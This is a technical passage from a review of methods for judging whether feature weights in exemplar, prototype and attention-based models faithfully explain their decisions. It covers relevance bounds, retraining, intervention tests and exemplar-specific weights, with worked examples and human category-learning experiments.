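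Standard software can solve both steps as linear programs. Minimising the sum of absolute values rules out (5, −5, 1), whose absolute values add up to 11 although a sum of 1 is possible. But it does not favour (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) over (0.6, 0, 0.4), since both add up to 1. In this example, the weights of features 1 and 2 can each range from 0 to 0.6, and the weight of feature 3 is exactly 0.4.

If the lower bound is above zero, the feature is strongly relevant, meaning nothing else can replace it. If only the upper bound is above zero, the feature is weakly relevant, meaning useful but replaceable. Real data contain noise, so Schulz and colleagues also ignore directions with very little variation and allow the sum in the second step to exceed the minimum by 1 per cent.

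They tested the method on artificial data with six features. Features 1 to 3 were noisy copies of one another, the classes depended on these together with feature 4, and features 5 and 6 were irrelevant. GMLVQ classified every training and test case correctly. Judging by its coefficients, feature 4 mattered most, features 1 and 3 mattered half as much, and feature 2 was useless. The bounds correctly showed that feature 4 was irreplaceable and features 1 to 3 were replaceable, and that each of the three could be as important as feature 4.

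Schulz and colleagues also applied the bounds to the wine spectra, this time sorting the wines into three classes by alcohol content. Every lower bound was zero, so no single channel was indispensable. The rewritten coefficients left the training error unchanged but cut the test error from 0.29 to 0.14. Coefficients that are equivalent on the training data can lead to different decisions on new cases, as with the case (1, 0, 1).

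These bounds describe different ways of writing the same trained model. Göpfert, Pfannschmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretation of Linear Classifiers by Means of Feature Relevance Bounds*, instead consider every linear classifier that does about as well as a trained one. They first train an ordinary linear classifier and record its training loss and the sum of its absolute weights. For each feature, they then find the smallest and largest weight that a linear classifier can give it without exceeding that loss or going more than slightly over that sum.

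On a standard breast-cancer data set with 30 features of cell nuclei, every feature had a lower bound of zero and an upper bound above zero. Göpfert and colleagues confirmed that they could leave out any one feature without making the classifier worse. This is unsurprising, because the data give the mean, standard error and worst value of ten properties, including the radius, perimeter and area of the same structures. When they used just the ten means, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that ranges from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.959 to 0.958. With just the ten standard errors, it fell to 0.889, and the standard error of the area became irreplaceable. Whether a feature is replaceable therefore depends on which others are available.

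This method applies more directly to some models than to others. Relevance LVQ with two classes and one prototype per class is a linear classifier, but the bounds apply to the coefficient 2λₖ(aₖ − bₖ), which depends on the gap between the prototypes as well as the relevance λₖ. In a prototype model with city-block distance and fixed prototypes, the log-odds are linear in c · wₖ, so a linear program can bound that product directly. The log-odds of an exemplar model are not linear in the weights, but a modeller can fix one weight at a series of values, refit the other parameters each time, and report the range of values over which the fit stays nearly as good as the best fit.

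### Training again without the first solution

Another way to find alternatives is to train a second classifier that cannot use what the first one used. Lövdal and Biehl (2024), in *Iterated Relevance Matrix Analysis (IRMA) for the identification of class-discriminative subspaces*, do this with GMLVQ. When there are two classes, training usually produces a classifier that depends on just one weighted sum of the features and ignores everything else in the data, some of which may be informative too. For two classes, their procedure is:

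1. Train GMLVQ and find the weighted sum it mainly depends on, which is the leading eigenvector of Λ.
2. Train again, removing that direction from Ω after every update.
3. Repeat, removing all the directions found so far, until the classifier does little better than chance.

Lövdal and Biehl first tried this on artificial data in which one feature separated the classes almost perfectly and another separated them less well. The first classifier gave almost all the relevance to the better feature and had a balanced accuracy of 0.99. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each class, so chance is 0.5 for two classes.) The second relied on the other feature and scored 0.68 on test data. The third scored 0.51, which is about chance, so no useful information was left for it to use.

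On the breast-cancer data, the second classifier performed almost as well as the first, even though it could not use the first one's weighted sum. Features 4 and 14 had seemed irrelevant in the first classifier but were the most important in the second, and feature 21 dominated the third. Balanced accuracy fell to 0.84 by the fifth classifier and 0.56 by the fifteenth. If the researchers had stopped after one round, they would have reported a profile that missed two features that a classifier could rely on and perform almost as well.

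An alternative classifier can also be less accurate. In a data set of image patches with seven classes, Lövdal and Biehl removed three directions per round, and balanced accuracy dropped from 0.89 in the first round to 0.81 in the second. The feature that was by far the most important in the second round had seemed irrelevant in the first. That feature was informative, but the second classifier was not an equally good substitute for the first.

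Five features of the breast-cancer data had relevances below 0.02 in all of the first four rounds, and Lövdal and Biehl suggest they could be considered irrelevant. Yet Göpfert and colleagues' bounds classed none of the 30 features as irrelevant. The two results are compatible because IRMA examines one classifier per round, while the bounds cover every linear classifier within the limits on loss and weight. Low relevance in a few good classifiers is therefore only weak evidence that a feature is useless.

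Two equally accurate classifiers can also make different decisions. If each diagnoses 95 per cent of patients correctly, they could disagree on as many as 10 per cent. IRMA can show that a classifier using other features would have been equally accurate, but not that it would have given a particular patient the same diagnosis.

### The dispute over attention in language models

Researchers who study neural language models had a similar argument in 2019. The models processed a text word by word, gave each position an attention weight, and classified the text from the weighted average. Tutek and Šnajder (2020) describe the dispute in *Staying True to Your Word*.

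Jain and Wallace searched for attention weights that were as different as possible from a trained model's own but left its prediction almost unchanged. They found such weights across several tasks, and some placed most of the attention on words that seemed irrelevant. This cast doubt on explaining a prediction by pointing to the words with the highest weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that an explanation need not be the only possible one, so finding alternative weights does not show that the original ones are wrong. They also argued that a model would rarely arrive at these alternative weights through training. To test this, they trained new models to reproduce the original model's predictions while using attention weights as different as possible, and found that training seldom led to the alternative weights. Tutek and Šnajder doubt this test, arguing that a model trained to copy another's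 mistakes will tend to use the same patterns in the data, and so will probably end up with similar attention weights anyway.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's first reply also applies to feature weights when the question is what a particular model relied on. A trained model calculates with its own weights, regardless of what other weights would have done. In the model with weights (0.6, 0, 0.4), changing feature 1 of the case (1, 1, 0) from 1 to 0 lowers P(A) from 0.731 to 0.007, while changing feature 2 has no effect. With weights (0, 0.6, 0.4), changing feature 2 lowers P(A) by the same amount, and changing feature 1 has no effect. Each set of weights correctly shows which of the two copies its own model uses. The reply is stronger here than in language models, where each attention weight applies to a vector that already blends several words.

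Their second reply does not apply to exemplar and prototype models, because alternative feature weights can be just as easy to reach by training as the original ones. When one feature duplicates another, every way of splitting the weight between them gives the same training error, and the starting values may determine which split training finds. In the breast-cancer data, when the first solution was unavailable, ordinary training found a second that was just as good.

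For claims about the data, Jain and Wallace's point is therefore the more important one. If other weights would have fitted equally well, the weights cannot show that the categories depend on feature 1 rather than feature 2. The same applies to claims about people. If features 1 and 2 agree in every stimulus of an experiment, a fitted GCM cannot show which of them the participants attended to.

### How to check a model's weights

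A practical check is to train the model many times and compare the results. Kaden, Karimi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluation of Rashomon Sets for Determination of Stable and Plausible Model Explanations*. For each of three data sets, they trained 100 small neural networks, kept those with about average accuracy, and grouped them by their rankings of feature importance. Each data set produced two or three groups, each giving a competing account of which features mattered. These networks have no prototypes or exemplars, but the method only needs one list of feature importances per model.

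For an exemplar or prototype model, each run should use a different random seed, a different resample of the training cases, and different starting weights. If features 1 and 2 are exact copies, they remain copies in every resample, so a learning rule that always starts with equal weights may return 0.3 and 0.3 every time. That agreement could be mistaken for evidence that the weights are unique.

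The next step is to set aside the runs that performed clearly worse, using a limit chosen in advance, and to report the range of each weight across the remaining runs. The range should be for c · wₖ (or γ · c · wₖ if γ varies), with the features in the same units. Averages alone can hide different solutions. If half the runs give (0.6, 0, 0.4) and half give (0, 0.6, 0.4), the average is (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). No run produced these weights, and they treat the case (1, 0, 1) differently from either solution. Grouping similar profiles, as Kaden and colleagues do, would reveal the two solutions.

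The results also depend on the importance measure. Kaden and colleagues grouped the same networks once by Shapley values and once by a measure calculated from the networks' weights. The two groupings scored between 0.07 and 0.26 on an index where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance-level agreement.

Wide ranges can also mean that the classes are hard to tell apart. *Discriminative Subspace Emersion from learning feature relevances across different populations* describes how heavy overlap between classes makes relevances vary from one classifier to the next, and treats the results of many training runs as a distribution. Accuracy should therefore appear next to the ranges.

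Finally, the analysis should group correlated features and add up their weights within each run. In the duplicated-feature example, the individual weights range from 0 to 0.6, but their sum is always 0.6. The data support the claim that the model relies on this pair of features, but they don't determine how the weight is split between the two. Simple addition works for the GCM and relevance LVQ. In GMLVQ, adding the squared coefficients of ten copies of a feature greatly understates their combined weight, so it is better to add the signed coefficients before squaring. This assumes that the features are on the same scale and rise and fall together.

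If the split within a group matters, the only real solution is to collect labelled cases in which the features disagree. A few cases like (1, 0, 1) would help show which weights in the table are closest to the truth. Giving the trained model a made-up case like this is an intervention. It would show which feature the model uses, but not which one it should have used.

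## Testing a weight explanation by intervention

Testing whether a model's weights describe its decisions requires changing a feature or a weight, measuring the effect on the output, and comparing that effect with what the weights implied. Training the model many times instead shows whether its weights could have been different. Most published intervention tests concern attention in neural networks, but the procedure also works for exemplar and prototype models, where a small example can be calculated by hand.

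### Turning the explanation into a prediction

Testing the claim that a model relied mainly on feature 2 requires a prediction about what should happen when that feature is removed. The usual prediction is that removing the feature with the highest weight will change the output most. A more demanding one is that the features will rank in the same order by effect as by weight. A weight explanation implies a still stronger prediction, that a feature with twice the weight should have twice the effect.

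Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build this step into their definition of faithfulness. They call an explanation faithful, relative to a model, a set of interventions and a tolerance, if it meets two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement means that the explanation predicts the effect of each intervention before anyone carries it out:

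|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

where Δ is the observed change in the output, Δ̂ is the change the explanation implies, and ξ is the tolerance. Validity means that the model has trained on altered states of the kind the interventions produce. Without it, the response may only show how the model behaves in unfamiliar territory.

In the earlier three-feature prototype model, it is easy to check whether an explanation agrees with the results of interventions. The features have weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 and contribute 1.2, 0 and −0.4 to the log-odds of A. Setting one feature's weight to zero, with the others unchanged, removes exactly that feature's contribution, so the contributions perfectly predict the effects of these interventions. The weights do not predict them, because feature 2 has the largest weight but setting it to zero leaves the log-odds unchanged.

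The test doesn't depend on the correct answer. A model can get a case wrong and still have a faithful explanation for what it did, as Serrano and Smith (2019) point out in *Is Attention Interpretable?*. But the prediction has to be about a specific output, because a feature can affect some outputs and not others. In the eight-item structure from Blair and colleagues' experiment, feature 3 affects some of the model's probabilities for item 111, but not the probability of A1.

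### Choosing the intervention

There are several ways to take a feature away from a model, and they answer different questions:

- **Replace its value with another.** What would the output be for a case that differed only in this feature?
- **Average the output over plausible values.** What would the output be, on average, if nobody knew the value?
- **Set its weight to zero and leave the other weights alone.** How much does the mismatch on this feature matter to the trained model?
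- **Set its weight to zero and rescale the others to sum to one.** What would happen if the other features took over this feature's share of the attention?
- **Retrain without it.** Can the other features make up for its loss?

The eight-item structure shows how much results can differ between interventions. Feature 1 separates the A categories from the B categories, feature 2 separates A1 from A2, and feature 3 separates B1 from B2. A GCM with equal weights and c = 6 assigns every item to its correct category with probability 0.776. The table shows how different ways of removing feature 3 affect one A item and one B item.

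| Intervention on feature 3 | P(A1) for 111 | P(B1) for 211 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.776 | 0.776 |
| Change its value from 1 to 2 | 0.776 | 0.105 |
| Average over the values 1 and 2 | 0.776 | 0.440 |
| Set its weight to zero, others unchanged | 0.776 | 0.440 |
| Set its weight to zero, others rescaled | 0.907 | 0.476 |
| Refit without it, c still 6 | 0.902 | 0.483 |

Setting the weight to zero without rescaling gives the clearest result. Item 111 does not depend on feature 3, while item 211's probability falls by more than 40 per cent. Averaging over the two values gives the same numbers here because the structure is perfectly balanced, but the two methods would give different numbers in most data sets.

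Rescaling raises the probability for item 111 to 0.907 because the other two weights grow from a third to a half, which has the same effect as raising c for those features. The rise has nothing to do with feature 3, but it makes that feature look as if it matters to the item. Serrano and Smith had a good reason to rescale when they tested text classifiers. Those models use attention weights to average the vectors for words or sentences, and removing a weight without rescaling shrinks the average towards zero in a way that never occurred in training. A GCM doesn't have this problem, because a weight of zero makes the case match every stored example on that feature, so leaving the other weights alone is the better default.

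Refitting reveals as much about the data as about the model. The refitted weights in the table, about 0.56 and 0.44, maximise the mean log-probability of the correct category. However the other two features are weighted, the probability of the correct category for item 211 can't rise above 0.5, because without feature 3 the item is identical to item 212. Feature 3 therefore carries information that neither of the others has.

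Averages over cases hide most of the differences between items. Setting feature 3's weight to zero lowers the probability of the correct category by 0.335 for each B item, exactly as much as setting feature 1's weight to zero does, but doesn't lower it for any A item. The mean probability falls from 0.776 to 0.608, a drop of 0.168, though no single item has a drop of that size. Feature 2 gives the same mean drop, and feature 1 gives a mean drop of 0.335, so the averages alone suggest that features 2 and 3 each matter half as much as feature 1.

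### Scoring the result

The simplest score is the share of cases in which the intervention changes the decision. Serrano and Smith used it on classifiers trained to sort questions by topic and reviews by rating. In the models for which they give these figures, removing the highest attention weight changed the decision in 9 to 14 per cent of cases, depending on the data set, while removing a randomly chosen weight changed it in 2 to 5 per cent. The highest weight was therefore more important than a random one, but the model usually reached the same decision without it. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence may be spread across a document, so that any of several sentences would be enough.

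The next test removed items from the top of a ranking downwards until the decision changed. If the attention weights identify what drives the decision, no other ranking should change it with far fewer removals than the attention ranking. But ranking items by gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as a weight changes, often did. In 10 of the 16 models whose vectors blended information from neighbouring words or sentences, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking in over half of the cases. For a GCM, the corresponding ranking would use the effect of a small change in each weight on the log-odds.

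Decision changes are a coarse measure of an intervention's effect. When feature 3's weight is zero, item 211 is equally likely to be a B1 or a B2, so whether the decision changes depends on how the software breaks ties. A fall in the chosen category's probability from 0.99 to 0.55 would not count as a change.

Another option is to rank the features by weight and by measured effect, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. In the three-feature prototype model, the weights give the order 2, 1, 3, and the sizes of the effects on the log-odds give the order 1, 3, 2. The rank correlation is −0.5. This means little with so few features, because three features have only six possible orders, so a random ranking would match the effects perfectly one time in six.

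When a model has many features, most of them hardly matter, and their order is mostly noise. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, therefore look only at the most influential word. They mask each word in turn to find the one whose masking lowers the model's confidence most, then count how far down the attention ranking it falls. They also add up the attention on the words ranked above it. In the prototype model, feature 1 has the largest effect but ranks second by weight, below a feature with 60 per cent of the weight.

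Two more scores test a set of features together. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed them for rationales, the snippets of text that a model offers as evidence for its answer. For a set R, and P the probability of the category the model originally chose,

comprehensiveness = P(all features) − P(all features except R)

sufficiency = P(all features) − P(only the features in R)

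Comprehensiveness measures how much the predicted probability falls when the set is removed, and sufficiency measures how much it falls when only the set is kept. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) explains that a faithful explanation should therefore have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. It is awkward to remember that lower sufficiency is better, and some researchers reverse its sign so that higher is better for both scores, as in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020). That study also found that rationales written by people do not necessarily score well on either.

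In the eight-item structure, there are three possible pairs for an explanation that names two features. The next table gives the scores for each pair when features are removed by setting their weights to zero, without rescaling the remaining weights.

| Pair of features | 111: comprehensiveness | 111: sufficiency | 211: comprehensiveness | 211: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.526 | 0 | 0.335 | 0.335 |
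| 1 and 3 | 0.335 | 0.335 | 0.526 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.335 | 0.335 | 0.335 | 0.335 |

Features 1 and 2 are a perfect explanation of item 111 because the probability stays at 0.776 when only those two features are kept. For item 211, the perfect pair is features 1 and 3. The model's weights are all equal, so they cannot be used to choose between the two pairs for either item.

Some studies measure the change in the error rate or the prediction error instead. Those scores depend on the correct answers, so they show which features help the model perform well. If a feature makes the model right in some cases and wrong in equally many others, intervening on it would leave the error rate unchanged, even though the model depends on it heavily.

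### Comparing with random and equal weights

For item 211, features 1 and 2 have a comprehensiveness of 0.335, but this is weak support for the explanation because features 2 and 3 have the same score and no pair has a lower one. Removing almost anything from a model makes its output worse, so a raw score is hard to interpret without a comparison.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, test an explanation by keeping the words with the highest importance scores, removing or replacing the rest, and measuring how much of the original prediction survives. They compare the result with those for 50 random sets of the same number of words. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that the explanation beats, so a useless explanation would score around 50 per cent. In their example, a model classifies "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78. The score is 0.50 with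 an empty input and 0.72 with only "gorgeous" and "seductive", so these two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79 per cent, of the prediction. If they beat 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate is 92 per cent.

Comparison with random removal often changes the conclusion. Basu and Chakraborty used both win rates and raw scores to judge which steps mattered in the written reasoning of ten recent language models. The two methods disagreed about comprehensiveness in 44 per cent of configurations. In 92 per cent of those disagreements, only the raw score was favourable, because removing random steps did about as much damage as removing the supposedly important ones.

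Random sampling is unnecessary when a model has few features. With 20 features, there are only 4,845 possible sets of four, so researchers can test them all and report exactly where the explanation's set ranks.

Comparing the effects of removing the highest-weighted and lowest-weighted inputs is a weak test of a weight explanation. Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026) made this comparison in *CVTA*, for a network that forecasts medical measurements by weighting recent values of other variables. Removing the three variables with the most attention raised the mean squared error by 0.0417, while removing the three with the least left it almost unchanged. They take this as evidence that the weights are faithful. But a variable with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to the calculation, so setting its weight to exactly zero was bound to change little. The comparison shows that the attention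 has some effect, but using three randomly chosen variables instead of the lowest three would have tested the ranking better.

Training a model with equal weights tests whether it needs to learn its attention weights. In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter trained text classifiers with attention fixed at equal weights for every position. On three of the tasks, these classifiers did about as well as ones that had learned their attention. They argue that there is no point in explaining a model by its attention if it performs just as well without it, and they dropped two of the data sets from their later tests.

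Training a model with equal weights is a fairer test than imposing them on a finished model. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) compared the two. In one set of results, equal weights lowered the score by 29.4 when imposed only after training, and by 10.4 when also used during training. Much of the larger drop came from a mismatch between the new weights and everything else the model had learned. The same mismatch would occur in a GCM if someone replaced the weights but kept the old c, or in relevance LVQ if they kept the old prototypes.

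Even a large drop in accuracy after shuffling shows only that the weights matter as a set, not that each weight reflects the importance of its input. Tutek and Šnajder shuffled the attention weights of trained classifiers or replaced them with equal ones. Changing the training procedure made the classifiers much more sensitive to these interventions, while their accuracy with intact weights stayed about the same. They stress that it remained to be shown whether a high weight marks an important word.

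In the eight-item structure, optimising the weights raises the probability of the correct category only from 0.776 to 0.787. By Wiegreffe and Pinter's standard, the learned weights explain almost none of this model's success, even though the model depends strongly on its features.

### How the choice of intervention changes the verdict

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models on four tasks, with 500 examples per task. Each explanation consisted of the 20 per cent of words with the highest scores. They removed the other words in two ways, by deleting them and by replacing them with words from other examples, after filtering out words that would give away the answer.

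On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, Llama 3.2's attention weights had a win rate of 86.4 per cent with deletion but 42.6 per cent, worse than chance, with replacement. A researcher who tried only one method would have called the explanation faithful or misleading depending on which one they chose. For Qwen 2.5, the win rates on the same task were 77.3 per cent with deletion and 77.5 per cent with replacement.

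Such reversals occurred in only 5 of 28 combinations of model and task. Basu and Chakraborty counted a win rate of at least 55 per cent as positive evidence, and in those five combinations the choice of method determined whether the attention weights reached it. Neither method always gave higher scores. On long film reviews, Llama 3.2's attention scored higher with replacement (91.8 per cent) than with deletion (71.3 per cent), perhaps because deleting most of a long review leaves a badly damaged text.

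Deleting words produces fragments unlike anything the model trained on, and replacing them can introduce words that push the answer in another direction. Basu and Chakraborty recommend using at least two methods and treating any difference between their results as uncertainty about the explanation. This is sensible, although agreement between two methods is weaker evidence if both produce equally strange inputs.

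Distance-based models are open to the same problem. Many programs remove a feature by setting it to zero. This is reasonable for standardised features, where zero is the mean, but in the eight-item structure the values are 1 and 2. Setting feature 3 of item 211 to zero puts the item outside the range of the stored examples. On that feature, it is now one unit from examples with a value of 1 and two units from those with a value of 2. The first group is still closer by one unit, so P(B1) stays at 0.776 and feature 3 seems not to matter. Doing the same to item 212 lowers the probability of its correct category from 0.776 to 0.105. A researcher could therefore make feature 3 seem important or irrelevant by choosing which item to test.

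Madsen and colleagues' validity condition is meant to prevent this. They train their language model on text with some words masked, so a masked word is a familiar input when they later use masking to measure a word's importance. In the eight-item structure, changing a feature from 1 to 2 meets the condition because it always produces another stored item, but setting the feature to zero fails it.

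Setting a weight to zero doesn't strictly meet this requirement either, because the model never trained with that weight at zero. In this example, it gives the same answer as averaging over the two familiar values, and that agreement is a good reason to trust it. When the two methods disagree, averaging over realistic values is easier to defend.

An alternative is to train the finished model further on altered inputs and then test it. Basu and Chakraborty object that this tests a different model from the one users will rely on. Their objection is strong when someone needs to audit a particular classifier, but weaker when the aim is to learn whether a kind of model can have faithful explanations. With a distance-based model, testers can often avoid the choice by drawing replacement values from real cases that resemble the one under test. For example, a bird with 8 cm legs should get a bill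 length that occurs in birds with legs of about that length.

### Redundant features

Replacing one value at a time works badly when features duplicate one another. Suppose the eight-item structure has a fourth feature that always equals feature 3, and the two features split feature 3's original weight, so each has a weight of one sixth. The model still gives every item a probability of 0.776 for its correct category. But the effect of feature 3 on item 211 depends heavily on which intervention is used, even if no weights are rescaled.

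| Intervention | P(B1) for 211 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.776 |
| Set the weight of one copy to zero | 0.644 |
| Set the weights of both copies to zero | 0.440 |
| Change the value of one copy only | 0.440 |
| Remove one copy and give the other its weight | 0.776 |

Setting one weight to zero lowers the probability by 0.132, and setting both to zero lowers it by 0.335, more than twice as much. Removing features one at a time therefore understates the pair's effect. Changing only one copy's value makes the copies contradict each other, which never happens in the data, and gives the model no basis for choosing between B1 and B2. Retraining without one copy could move its weight to the other, and the feature would then appear to have no effect.

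The drop to 0.644 shows that the model uses feature 3, and retraining shows that it could also work without it. An intervention has to remove or change both copies to measure how much the model depends on the information they share. Features should be grouped by their correlations before anyone sees the test results. Otherwise it would be easy to keep regrouping them until the explanation passed.

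### Faithful for one kind of case and not another

A weight explanation can pass the test for some of a model's decisions and fail it for others. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (Won, 2026) found this in a network that detects attempts to fool voice-recognition systems with synthetic speech or a recording of the real speaker. The network uses acoustic measurements to decide how much attention to give each of 13 layers of a pretrained speech model.

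Won set one layer at a time to zero in the attention calculation, without retraining, and recorded the rise in the error rate. Won then correlated these rises with the layers' attention weights. For replayed recordings, the rank correlation was 0.62 (p = 0.03), so zeroing layers with higher attention weights tended to raise the error rate more. For synthetic speech, it was −0.28 (p = 0.35), which is no evidence of a relationship in either direction.

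This was not apparent from the attention weights. When Won resampled the test recordings 200 times, the average rank correlation between the resulting sets of weights was 0.993. This consistency shows that the average weights do not depend on which recordings were sampled, but it cannot show that the classifier uses what the weights select.

A further intervention suggests why the two kinds of attack differ. Won removed everything that the attention calculation passes to the classifier. The error rate rose from 2.00 to 2.76 per cent on replayed recordings but fell from 2.19 to 1.52 per cent on synthetic speech. Since the classifier did better on synthetic speech without this information, there was little reason to expect the most heavily weighted layers to be the most useful there. Won's explanation is that attention determines how information is mixed, while the classifier determines how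 much the mixture counts.

The evidence is limited because 13 layers give an imprecise correlation and all the results come from a single random seed, so another training run might produce different ones. The network also passes an average of all 13 layers directly to the classifier, and Won left this average intact. The test therefore measures each layer's effect through the attention calculation, not its total effect on the network's output. Still, it would have been a mistake to test the weights on replayed recordings and assume the result held for synthetic speech, or to pool the two.

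### From neural attention to weights on raw features

These experiments all studied attention in neural networks, so their success rates are not estimates of how often the weights of a GCM or relevance LVQ are faithful. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that attention often fails as an explanation because networks blend the inputs before weighting them. Weights on raw features don't have this problem. But blending cannot be the only cause of failure, because Serrano and Smith tested only whether the weights describe the importance of the blended vectors and found them unreliable even for that.

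Won's explanation also applies to weights on raw features, because they too act before the decision. In ALCOVE, for example, a feature can change how strongly a stored example responds without changing the output if training has left that example with association weights of zero.

Random comparisons, a second method of intervention and separate results for different kinds of case are therefore just as necessary for distance-based models, and they take much less computation. Basu and Chakraborty needed 50 random sets for each text because they could not try every combination of words. In the eight-item structure, there are only seven ways to remove one or more of the three features, so 56 calculations cover every item. Listing each result with its item and category makes it easy to see when a feature matters for all the B items and none of the A items.

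## Models whose weights change with the case

In the eight-item structure with c = 6, the best global set of weights gives the correct category a probability of only 0.787. If the model could ignore feature 3 for A items and feature 2 for B items, and split the weight evenly between the other two, the probability would be 0.907 for every item.

Several models have weights that change with the case. They differ in what each set of weights belongs to, which determines the patterns of attention a model can represent and how many weights it needs. The last column of the table gives that number for the eight-item structure, which has three features and four categories.

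| Model | Each set of weights belongs to | Where the weights come from | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GCM | the whole task | fitting to people's answers | 3 |
| Exemplar-specific GCM (GCM-ISW) | a stored exemplar | comparing training items in pairs | 24, plus 3 shared |
| Region-specific GCM | a region of feature space | fitting to people's answers | 6 |
| Local relevance LVQ | a class or prototype | reducing classification error | 12 |
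| Outcome-indexed network | a predicted outcome | reducing each outcome's error | 12 |
| Sampling model (SEA) | nothing, as it stores no weights | choosing which feature to look at next | 0 |

### Weights for each stored exemplar

Aha and McNulty (1989) pointed out in *Learning Relative Attribute Weights For Instance-Based Concept Descriptions* that Nosofsky's account of the GCM did not include a way to learn the weights. They added one, along with a version that learns a separate set of weights for each category. Aha and Goldstone (1990), in *Learning Attribute Relevance in Context in Instance-Based Learning Algorithms*, gave every stored exemplar its own set. They had in mind cases such as predicting whether a politician will support a bill on abortion. The politician's past voting record is a poor guide if most constituents hold the opposite view, but a good one if the politician isn't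 seeking re-election.

They called the model GCM-ISW, for instance-specific weights. Whenever a training item x arrives, the model compares it with each stored exemplar y. For each feature k, it keeps an estimate pₖ of how often two similar items with similar values on k belong to the same category. Each comparison changes this estimate:

change in pₖ = learning rate × (r − pₖ) × s(x, y) × closeness on feature k

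Here r is 1 if x and y share a category and 0 if they don't, and closeness falls exponentially as the mismatch on k grows. The weight is pₖ − (1 − pₖ), rescaled so that the weights sum to one. If items with similar values on a feature share a category only half the time, the feature's weight is zero. This rule estimates each feature's usefulness directly from pairs of items, whereas ALCOVE's learning rule uses the model's prediction errors.

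Every comparison updates a shared set of weights, and comparisons with a particular exemplar also update that exemplar's own set. When the model classifies a case, it blends the two:

weight on k = q · (exemplar's weight) + (1 − q) · (shared weight), with q = (1 − |xₖ − yₖ|)^0.5

The features range from 0 to 1. Suppose an exemplar's own weight on a feature is 0.9 and the shared weight is 0.5. The weight is then 0.86 for a case that differs from the exemplar by 0.19 on that feature, 0.70 for a difference of 0.75, and 0.50 for a difference of 1.

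Without blending, an exemplar with all its weight on height would perfectly match any case of the same height, however much the two differed in width. With shared weights of 0.5 each and a difference in width of 0.84, blending raises the weight on width from 0 to 0.30, so the difference again reduces their similarity.

Aha and Goldstone tested GCM-ISW on artificial categories with ten features, using 20 pairs of training and test sets. When four categories each depended on a different feature, a single shared set of weights converged to 0.25 on each of the four relevant features, and separate sets for each category did better. They then made membership depend on any one of five features having an extreme value, so that members of the same category could qualify through different features. On this task, GCM-ISW was significantly more accurate than the model with one set of weights per category.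 It did no better than the simpler models on the simpler tasks, and Aha and Goldstone acknowledge that it adds an "enormous number" of parameters.

### Do people use different weights for different items?

Two years later, Aha and Goldstone tested whether people weight features differently from one item to the next (*Concept Learning and Flexible Weighting*, 1992). In two experiments with 20 students each, students learned to sort pictures of a square with a line inside into two categories. The square had eight possible sizes, from 2.0 to 7.5 cm, and the line had eight possible positions from left to right. Students trained on twelve pictures, six per category, until they had classified the whole set four times without error. They then classified all 64 combinations of size and position, 52 of them new.

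In Experiment 1, the training items formed two clusters, one of small squares and one of large squares. Among the small squares, size separated the categories, and the slightly larger ones were in A. Among the large squares, line position separated them, and those with the line slightly further to the right were in A. Aha and Goldstone were most interested in four new items, each as close to an A item as to a B item.

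| Item | Nearest A item differs in | Nearest B item differs in | Students choosing B | GCM-ISW's probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W (small square) | size | line position | 90% | 75% |
| X (small square) | line position | size | 10% | 37% |
| Y (large square) | line position | size | 70% | 57% |
| Z (large square) | size | line position | 20% | 33% |

Items W and Z are each one step in size from an A item and one step in line position from a B item. Yet 90 per cent of students put W in B and 80 per cent put Z in A. No GCM with city-block distance and a single global set of weights can match both majorities, whatever the value of c, because it puts W in B only if size has the larger weight and Z in A only if line position does. The same conflict arises between X and Y.

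Experiment 2 ruled out the explanation that the two sizes that separated the categories among the small squares, and the two line positions that separated them among the large ones, simply looked unusually different. It moved the training items so that the critical items should change category, and they did. Now 85 per cent of students put W in A, 85 per cent put Y in A, 85 per cent put X in B, and 90 per cent put Z in B.

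Aha and Goldstone compared three models with the students' answers. GCM-NW weights both features equally, GCM-SW learns one set of weights shared by all exemplars, and GCM-ISW adds a set of weights for each exemplar.

| | GCM-NW | GCM-SW | GCM-ISW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation over 64 items, Experiment 1 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Correlation over 64 items, Experiment 2 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Correlation over 4 critical items, Experiment 1 | −0.42 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
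| Correlation over 4 critical items, Experiment 2 | −0.42 | −0.84 | 0.95 |
| Critical items on which the model agrees with the majority | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Free parameters | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The significance tests provide weaker evidence than the reported values suggest. Over the 64 items of Experiment 1, the reported Z values for GCM-ISW's advantage are 2.75 over GCM-NW and 2.61 over GCM-SW. The formula behind these values treats the weaker model's correlation as a known constant. Allowing for sampling error in both correlations, as if they were independent, would reduce the values to 1.94 and 1.85, just below the usual threshold of 1.96. A proper test would also account for the fact that both models are compared with the same answers. With only four critical items, GCM-ISW's advantage over GCM-SW in Experiment 1 reached p < 0.1 but not the usual 0.05 level, even by the original formula.

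GCM-ISW also makes some large errors that the correlations don't show. Its probabilities in Experiment 1 range from 17 to 78 per cent, while the students' choices range from 0 to 95 per cent. For one untrained item, a fairly small square with its line right of centre, the model gave B a probability of 48 per cent, but only 5 per cent of students chose B.

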